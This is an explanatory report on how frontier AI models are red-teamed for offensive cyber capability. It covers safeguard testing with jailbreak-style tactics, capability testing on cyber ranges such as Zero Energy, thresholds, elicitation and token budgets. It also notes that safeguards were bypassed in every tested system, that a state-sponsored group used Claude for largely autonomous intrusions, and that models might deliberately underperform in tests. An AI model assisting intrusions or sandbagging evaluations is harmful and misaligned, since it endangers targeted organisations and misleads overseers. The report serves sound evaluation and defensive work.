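# Red-teaming frontier AI models for cyber-offence capability: methods, limits and the shortage of specialists

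## What cyber-capability red teams do

In cyber-capability red-teaming, specialists test how far an AI model can carry out or assist offensive cyber operations, such as finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them and breaking into networks. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Few of these models are designed for hacking, but developers train them to write and repair code, and the skill of working out why a program fails also helps in making one fail on purpose. Developers and governments want to know what a model could do for an attacker, preferably before it goes on sale, so they need people who know how to break into computers. In Britain, a government body called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work.

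### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the course of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, and an exploit is a working way of abusing it, usually a piece of code. The difference matters in testing because many flaws never yield a usable exploit, and a model that flags a suspicious line of code hasn't yet shown that it can exploit it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and for which no fix exists.

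One case in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* involves a vulnerability, an exploit and a zero-day. Irregular tests models for their developers, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model found a memory-handling error in a widely used open-source database (the vulnerability) and wrote code that used the error to run commands with the database server's own rights (the exploit). The error was previously unknown and present in the latest release, which made it a zero-day. Irregular is reporting it to the people who can fix it and has withheld the technical details.

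Breaking into an organisation usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, scanning the target and gathering information about it, then gains initial access, perhaps through an unpatched server or a stolen password. The first account can usually do very little, so the attacker tries privilege escalation, gaining further rights, ideally an administrator's. The attacker then moves between machines ("lateral movement") until reaching the objective, such as copying research files or taking control of the whole network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, adds two more stages for securing a stable presence and for collecting passwords and other credentials. Real intruders go back and repeat stages. A model with an independent four-in-five chance of getting through each of five stages gets through all five only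 about one time in three.

A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a computer system, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for its next step. A model connected to tools and run in such a loop is called an agent. Booz Allen argues that the unit of risk is now the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, and that testing models in isolation understates the danger. Booz Allen has services to sell, but its argument is sound. It also complicates what follows, because every test score applies to a model in a particular scaffold.

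### Three activities that share a name

In ordinary computer security, a red team tests an organisation by attacking it, with its consent and under agreed rules, so that its managers can learn whether their defences and staff would stop a real intruder. These tests need not involve AI.

Safeguard testing instead examines the protections around a model. Testers pose as malicious users and record whether the model's refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, does this. In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies, marking a violation when a reply was oriented towards attack and specific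 enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model, which UK AISI defines as one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Every closed frontier model was under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

Under its wider method, Scale also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. This rule is specific to cyber work, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Both use port scans, for example, to find open entry points in a network. Graders score the request before they look at the reply, since a harmless reply makes the request look innocent in hindsight. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to doing harm.

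Scale sells this testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, and the post is partly an advertisement for it. Each of the 1,849 prompts was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as a coding agent, which is how attackers use it, and having human experts judge what it builds. A violation rate mainly measures compliance. It doesn't show whether a model that answers the prompts could attack a real network, or how dangerous a model that refuses them would be if somebody found a way round the refusals.

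Capability testing is for that second case. The developer switches the safeguards off, and the testers find out what the model can do. They test this way because safeguards fail. UK AISI found some form of bypass for every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and anyone who holds an open-weight model can remove its protections. The results show how much capability the safeguards have to block, not what a member of the public could do with the released product.

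### Who does the testing

Developers run the first tests because they have access to a model before anyone else. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team "stress-tests AI systems to understand the full extent of their current capabilities". The team also examines competitors' models. It judged GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to be strong at building complete exploits without human help, and complained that its makers had released it without meaningful safeguards. OpenAI measures its models against capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger protections. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest threshold. Google DeepMind runs its own cyber evaluations of Gemini.

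Among governments, the British and American institutes do the most visible work. Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and it often gets access to models before launch, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes. Its American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. By October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling the Commerce Department's testing unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

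By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that nobody outside the developer had seen. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for testing in classified settings. It also reports that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI and the UK AISI also work together. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

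Outside firms such as Irregular also red-team models. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* lists work on many Anthropic and OpenAI releases, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 to the GPT-5 family, and Anthropic has used a scoring framework that Irregular devised. Irregular calls the developers its partners and thanks them in print. A firm in this position depends on the developers' goodwill for access, though this doesn't prove that its evaluations are lenient.

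SpecterOps, an American security company with a background in conventional red-teaming, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks of many steps. It advertises in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that the people who design the ranges carry out the same attacks on real clients. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 to find out whether models could act and copy themselves without human control. She told TIME in 2024 that METR chose autonomy partly because testing it takes less specialised expertise than testing in areas such as biosecurity. Hacking is not METR's main subject, but the ability to work alone for hours is most of what an automated intruder needs. RAND, a much older American non-profit that does policy research largely for government, also studies the security risks of advanced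 AI.

### From quizzes to networks

Much of the early cyber testing of chatbots consisted of exam-style security questions, which showed little beyond what the model had read. Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) tested more than this. They are staged hacking exercises, also used in human competitions, which the player solves by recovering a hidden string. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, models' success rate on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. Late in 2025, Irregular wrote that tests with a single flaw in a marked spot, standard a year earlier, were no longer enough because new models were starting to solve nearly all of them. Testers moved on to running agents in cyber ranges. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four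 months ago* describes UK AISI's range "The Last Ones", which has four subnetworks and about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours' work for a human expert. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that by May a later version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten.

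### One engagement, from threat model to finding

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects because it had no active defenders and little defensive software. UK AISI conceded that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). The institute built a series of harder ranges to find out. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, and its first use is an example of how an engagement proceeds.

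A red-team exercise begins with a threat model, which defines who is attacking, what access they start with and what they want. In Zero Energy, the victim is a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The attacker can reach the company's network but has no login, works without human help, and wants administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

Building the Zero Energy range took five months. UK AISI worked with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, helped to review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network in three separately managed parts (corporate, management and research), with a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. The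 builders did not deliberately include a route to the objective. SpecterOps' commercial ranges have known solutions, so an agent that fails there has missed a route that exists. Zero Energy had no known solution, so a failure might have meant that no route existed, but a success would mean that the model had found one the builders had not planned.

The testers turned off the models' cyber safeguards and cut the range off from the internet. They gave each agent only an objective and an attacking machine with standard security tools. A run succeeded only if the agent recovered the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished (an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and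 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. The figure of about five hours in some press reports is for its fastest run.

Besides counting successes, the testers examined how the agents had worked. Help Net Security reports that they saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to check them and build or repair their own tools, behaviour that none of the institute's earlier ranges had produced. The testers also found that they had misconfigured the range, giving the agents more access to internal systems at the start than intended, though no credentials. The runs were supposed to begin outside the company's defences but in effect began partly inside, so they are weak evidence about initial access and much better evidence about the later stages. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately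 in the next version.

The written report gives the test conditions along with the result. No security team was watching the network, one Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and there were no cloud services or real employees. UK AISI nonetheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post. That is a fair description of what the models can do in a network like this one, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might well improve the result, but it does not establish a minimum success rate against a company with people on watch. Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

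UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. AISI published its account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on 1 December.

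## Deciding which attacks to test for

UK AISI built Zero Energy to test one kind of attack, the takeover of a company's Windows systems. A model that is good at this isn't necessarily good at email fraud or sabotaging a power grid. Testers can't try every attack, so they need a way to decide which ones matter.

Most developers start from an outcome they fear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The harm must also be one that attackers could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says a model might make large cyberattacks more likely in two ways. It could let less capable people carry them out, or it could increase the damage an attack does. The first possibility calls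 for tests that assume an unskilled attacker, and the second for tests that assume a skilled one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, sets out the next steps in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The team writes a threat model that includes the attacker's skills and resources and the target's defences. It divides the attack into stages and looks for the bottleneck, the stage that most limits attackers today. Then it writes a task that a model can do well only if the model could help attackers at that stage.

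Suppose a team fears that a criminal gang will shut down a hospital group's computers and demand a ransom. The gang has competent programmers but nobody who can find new vulnerabilities, and the hospitals install software updates promptly. The gang can easily gather information about the hospitals and write the ransom note, but it is stuck without an exploit for an up-to-date server. The team should therefore give the model a copy of the server software, without hinting where to look, and see whether it can produce a working exploit. If the hospitals were slow to install updates, the gang could use a published exploit, and the team would need a different test.

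### Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned these steps into a method. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it makes attacks cheaper. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, which has limited the most complex attacks to well-funded groups. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. Testers would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve.

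To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which came from over 20 countries and which Google's threat-intelligence staff had catalogued. People had asked for help with researching published vulnerabilities, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and adding encryption to malicious software. The researchers also used records of past breaches. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and stood to gain from AI, and they settled on seven archetypes:

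- phishing, which tricks people into giving up information or opening malicious files;
- malware, such as ransomware and worms;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept or alter communications;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages.

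These attack types overlap, since a phishing email can deliver malware and malware can use a zero-day. They work better as a checklist than as a classification.

The researchers then looked for the bottlenecks using a seven-stage model of an attack from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They chose 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what each stage would cost to repeat. The experts had to assume that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers priced the labour using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

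Weaponisation accounted for the largest share of the cost, at about 36%, followed by reconnaissance at about 19%. Rodriguez and colleagues describe these as averages over the attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck. But the figures for all seven stages add up to roughly 100%, and four of them are below the 10% cut-off for a bottleneck, so they look more like averages over all 13 attacks. The dollar figures are even less reliable, because removing SolarWinds from the sample cuts the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500. The ranking is plausible, but it is based on the estimates of ten people at one company.

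### Where a saving matters

A hypothetical attack shows why testers consider how long each stage takes. An expert would need 160 hours to carry it out, including 10 for reconnaissance and 80 for exploit development.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Reconnaissance cut by 90% | Exploit development halved | Exploit development cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit development | 80 | 80 | 40 | 8 |
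| Everything else | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 160 | 151 | 120 | 88 |

A model that is excellent at reconnaissance saves 9 hours, less than 6% of the total, while one that only halves the exploit work saves 40 hours, or 25%. In the last column, reconnaissance still takes 10 hours, but its share of the attack has risen from 6% to 11%, so it has become a bottleneck under DeepMind's rule. A team therefore has to repeat the analysis whenever models improve.

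Hours saved are also a poor measure for attackers who can't do a stage at all. A percentage reduction in hours wouldn't show that a model had made the attack possible for the gang in the hospital example by supplying the exploit.

### The 50 challenges, and what has changed since

Rodriguez and colleagues measured the skills behind the bottlenecks with 50 capture-the-flag tasks from the private library of a testing firm, Pattern Labs. The tasks were unpublished, so the model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some tasks involved exploiting a flaw in a single machine or service, others escaping detection, and others reaching an objective across a simulated network. The model had 30 turns at each task, with one command per turn.

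The model solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both of the most basic, four of the eight easy, four of the 28 medium and one of the 12 hard tasks. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got the syntax of a command wrong, or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also warned that other testers concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion, where this model did best.

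The framework was supposed to produce a "cost differential score" showing how much cheaper a model made an attack, but the published results were success rates and a heatmap of possible savings. Nobody can work out from a 6% success rate how many hours an attacker would save, so linking test results to real threats, which was the framework's purpose, still depends partly on judgement.

The scores are now out of date. OpenAI's models went from 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI used its own exercise, so the figures aren't comparable with DeepMind's, but the rise was rapid. A year later, exploitation was no longer an obvious weakness. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6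 Cyber model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

The developer made this count itself, and researchers worked alongside the model. But if the count is even roughly right, people with access to such a model are closer to the last column of the table than to the first. Most of the remaining effort would then go into the other stages, such as moving through a network and staying hidden, so testers have more reason to measure those.

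### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for cyber security. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A hardened target is one whose owners have taken steps to make it difficult to attack.

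A model is Critical if it meets either of two criteria, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms. The first is that, with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" "without human intervention" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, told only in broad terms what to achieve, it can work out a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack.

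*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objected to the emphasis on automation, because a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. Less than 17 months after publishing the text, OpenAI ruled that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The definition of Critical seems to have survived at least until November, when The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explained GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating in much the same terms.

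Other developers draw the line elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026:

| Developer | Ability that would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
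| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Taking over a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or causing widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft (High) | Helping people of low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| Microsoft (Critical) | Helping a low-skilled person to exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert to use new strategies against hardened targets |

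The forum finds that most of these policies cover models that could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that could carry out a whole attack by themselves. Nearly every developer also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step. But the members have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or how well secured a target must be, and the forum admits that nobody yet knows what combination of test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold is the least specific in the table, which is odd, given that the company produced the bottleneck analysis.

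The forum also points out that the policies focus on unskilled attackers and contain little about how the best-resourced groups might use a model. Microsoft's reference to experts is an exception.

### Thresholds as probabilities

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, make a broader criticism in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They object to words such as "meaningful", to missing baselines, and to policies that don't make clear whether the developer is judging the model alone or the model as used by a particular attacker. They also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, since most fields that manage risk work with probabilities.

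A few developers have tried numerical thresholds. Magic, an AI company, sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. A numerical threshold is still ambiguous unless it specifies whether it applies to one stage or the whole attack. In the invented attack, cutting exploit development time by 90% is a tenfold improvement at that stage, but it reduces the whole attack from 160 hours to 88, which is less than a twofold improvement. Whether the model crosses either threshold would therefore depend on which improvement the developer measured.

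Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which quantities influence which others. Each node has a set of possible states, with probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend on the states of any nodes whose arrows point to it.

An invented network with two nodes is enough to show the arithmetic. One node is the quality of the exploits a model writes, with a 20% chance that they are of expert standard. The other is whether a certain kind of attack succeeds. The chance of success is 30% with expert exploits and 5% with lesser ones, so the overall chance is:

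0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10%.

The model then passes an exploit-writing test. An expert-level model would pass it 90% of the time and a lesser one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is expert-level rises to:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.43, or 43%.

Replacing 20% with 43% in the first calculation raises the chance of a successful attack to about 16%. If the developer had set its limit at 15%, this result would put the model over it. If the test were easier, and lesser models passed it 60% of the time, the same pass would raise the chance only to about 12%, and the model would stay under the limit. Changing one input at a time like this is called sensitivity analysis. The developer can use it to see which uncertainties are worth spending money to reduce.

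A real network would need many more nodes, covering defences and attackers' behaviour as well as the model. Jackson and colleagues would take the probabilities from tests, incident records and expert judgement, giving more weight to more confident experts. They illustrate the approach with phishing, and note that engineers already use these networks for rare accidents such as ship collisions.

They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their published figures. Somebody would have to keep revising the network, including its structure, as attackers changed their methods. No calculation can determine whether 15% is the right limit, because that depends on how much risk society will accept. For now, the method is more useful for making a developer write down its assumptions than for producing a figure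 on which to base a release decision.

### What banned attackers used a model for

All these threat models contain guesses about how attackers will behave. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides a way to check some of these guesses. It studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches the users' requests to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques, yielding 13,873 observations. It also scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

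DeepMind's ranking of costs holds up fairly well. About 560 of the accounts, or 67%, used Claude to develop malware, which belongs to the stage Google's experts judged the most expensive. DeepMind's complaint that evasion tests are neglected also looks justified, since 84% of the users sought help avoiding defences. These requests don't prove that the model helped, however, and some users may have got little from it that they couldn't have found elsewhere.

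The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to their skill or the danger they pose, although security analysts have often taken a wide range as a sign of an accomplished attacker. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Testers may therefore learn less than they expect from counting the techniques a model can perform.

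What users did with the model mattered more. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, but their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. DeepMind's benchmark includes weights based on how common each technique is in real attacks. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of Anthropic's observations, so a tester who weighted tasks by frequency would give almost no weight to the activity that best distinguished the high-risk accounts.

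The sample may miss the most skilled attackers, because it contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The risk score also includes the model's contribution, so the link between hands-on techniques and high scores may partly result from how the score is calculated. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

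One case shows a gap in the threat models themselves. A state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users. Its scaffold set it apart by letting Claude run security tools, choose its next step and carry an intrusion from one stage to the next with little human help. MITRE ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of orchestration. Testing each bottleneck separately might also miss it, because a model that can complete every stage in isolation may still fail to get from one to the next.

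## Getting a model to show its full ability

GTG-1002 got so much out of Claude partly because it had built a good scaffold. A tester who gives the same model a worse scaffold will underestimate what an existing attacker can do with it. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at or near its full ability during a test. It matters because a failure is much harder to interpret than a success. An agent that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have stopped it too early, left out a tool or worded the instructions badly.

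### Setting up the model

Testers first choose which version of the model to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber evaluations before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again as close to release as possible. The first round is meant to measure the model's maximum ability. Safeguards would distort that measurement, because a run stopped by a filter at the twentieth step would look like a failure to hack. Developers test again near release because they keep training the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did between the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested.

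A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, which developers measure in tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from UK AISI, tested models with limits of at least 200,000 tokens. An agent attacking a network can get through hundreds of times that number, so the scaffold has to condense what has already happened. In the study's main experiments, whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. An agent with a bad summary, or none, may lose track of a password it found hours before.

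The agent also needs tools, such as a command line and pwntools, a library for writing exploits. Without them, it has to use part of its budget to build substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have no standard way of equipping their agents, which makes their results hard to compare.

Instructions can also lower a score. An agent may stop because it wrongly thinks it has finished, or keep submitting the same wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore let agents submit up to 999 answers, and after each one prompted them to refine it or try something substantially different. In the cyber tests they drew on, the agents also learned whether they had completed the task. This is realistic because a hacker usually finds out whether an exploit has worked, though the same feedback would be a large advantage in a mathematics exam.

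Testers also have to decide whether to give hints. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) split hacking tasks into intermediate steps because the models at the time couldn't do many of the tasks whole. Without this guidance, the agents solved only tasks that human teams had finished in 11 minutes or less. Step-by-step guidance shows where an agent gets stuck, but a score obtained with it doesn't measure what the model can do alone. A test without hints can understate what a skilled attacker could do with the agent, because the attacker could steer it past an obstacle. Zero Energy had no hints, and UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security points out.

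Even a careful set-up can't guarantee a full effort, since a model might deliberately underperform.

### The token budget

Every run needs a stopping point, which testers can set in tokens, turns, hours or dollars. As METR (2026) notes, evaluators usually compare agents at a fixed expenditure. This keeps tests affordable and comparable, and for a long time it did little harm, because most models soon got stuck and a bigger budget mostly led to more failed attempts. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini model probably wouldn't have succeeded much more often without its limit of 30 turns per task.

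That changed with the models released from November 2025 onwards. UK AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private tasks with far higher limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

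UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over five points, so another five points would require about 100 million tokens per attempt.

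UK AISI and Irregular could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Newer models gained more from long runs than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold can't fully explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how many points a better scaffold would add, and testers have much firmer figures for the effect of tokens.

Single runs were fairly cheap. UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average at the 50-million limit, and always less than $60, while Irregular's most expensive challenges cost nearly $100. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in UK AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 per model. Many repeats or much longer tasks would raise the total.

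A tight token budget lowers results most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work, though individual tasks vary widely. No model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

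UK AISI nevertheless chose a much lower cap of 2.5 million tokens per task for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It was estimating time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Without the cap, the best models solved so much of the test suite that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon. The low cap also kept new results comparable with old ones. UK AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do because of the cap and its simple scaffold.

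Its suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but was not fully reliable on the sixth. When the testers removed the cap, it solved the sixth every time. The model and the task were the same, so the limited budget had caused the earlier failures.

Across the whole suite, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain. As of May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the estimate is an extrapolation unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

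More tokens don't improve performance on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau can also be misleading, because it may come from a time limit or a cap on turns when the model could have gone further.

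### Several tries

Testers also decide how many times an agent may try. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success on each independent try. It fails once with probability 0.7, and it fails five times in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17. The chance of at least one success in five tries is therefore:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%.

The chance that all five tries succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

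| Chance of success on each try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% |

A criminal who wants a working exploit for a piece of software can run the agent repeatedly on a private copy and discard the failures, so the middle column shows this attacker's chances. The right-hand column applies to a military planner who needs several attacks to work on the same night. If a developer reports only an average success rate, readers have to work out either figure themselves, which they can do only if the tries are independent.

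An agent with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries if the tries are independent, but often they aren't. An average of 30% over ten tasks could mean that the agent has a 30% chance at each one, or that it always solves three and never solves the other seven, in which case five tries are no better than one. On a live network, a clumsy first attempt may also alert the defenders, who then fix the vulnerability. The 83% is therefore a much better guide to attempts on a private copy of the target than to repeated attacks on the same company.

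Testers with a budget of 100 million tokens must also choose between one long run and ten runs of 10 million each. On The Last Ones, none of the ten short runs would have finished, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate shorter attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least where an agent works in an environment that changes as it acts, which is the case in hacking tasks.

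Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, it comes to about $33. When the budget per run is very small, cost per success is high because hardly any run succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget at which cost per success is lowest. That makes sense for estimating what an economical attacker would spend, but an intelligence service that wants one particular target may be willing to pay far more.

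### What a handful of runs can establish

Long runs take time, so testers often do only a few. UK AISI normally gives a model five attempts at each capture-the-flag task and about ten at a cyber range. So few attempts leave wide uncertainty about the model's true success rate, which testers can express as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

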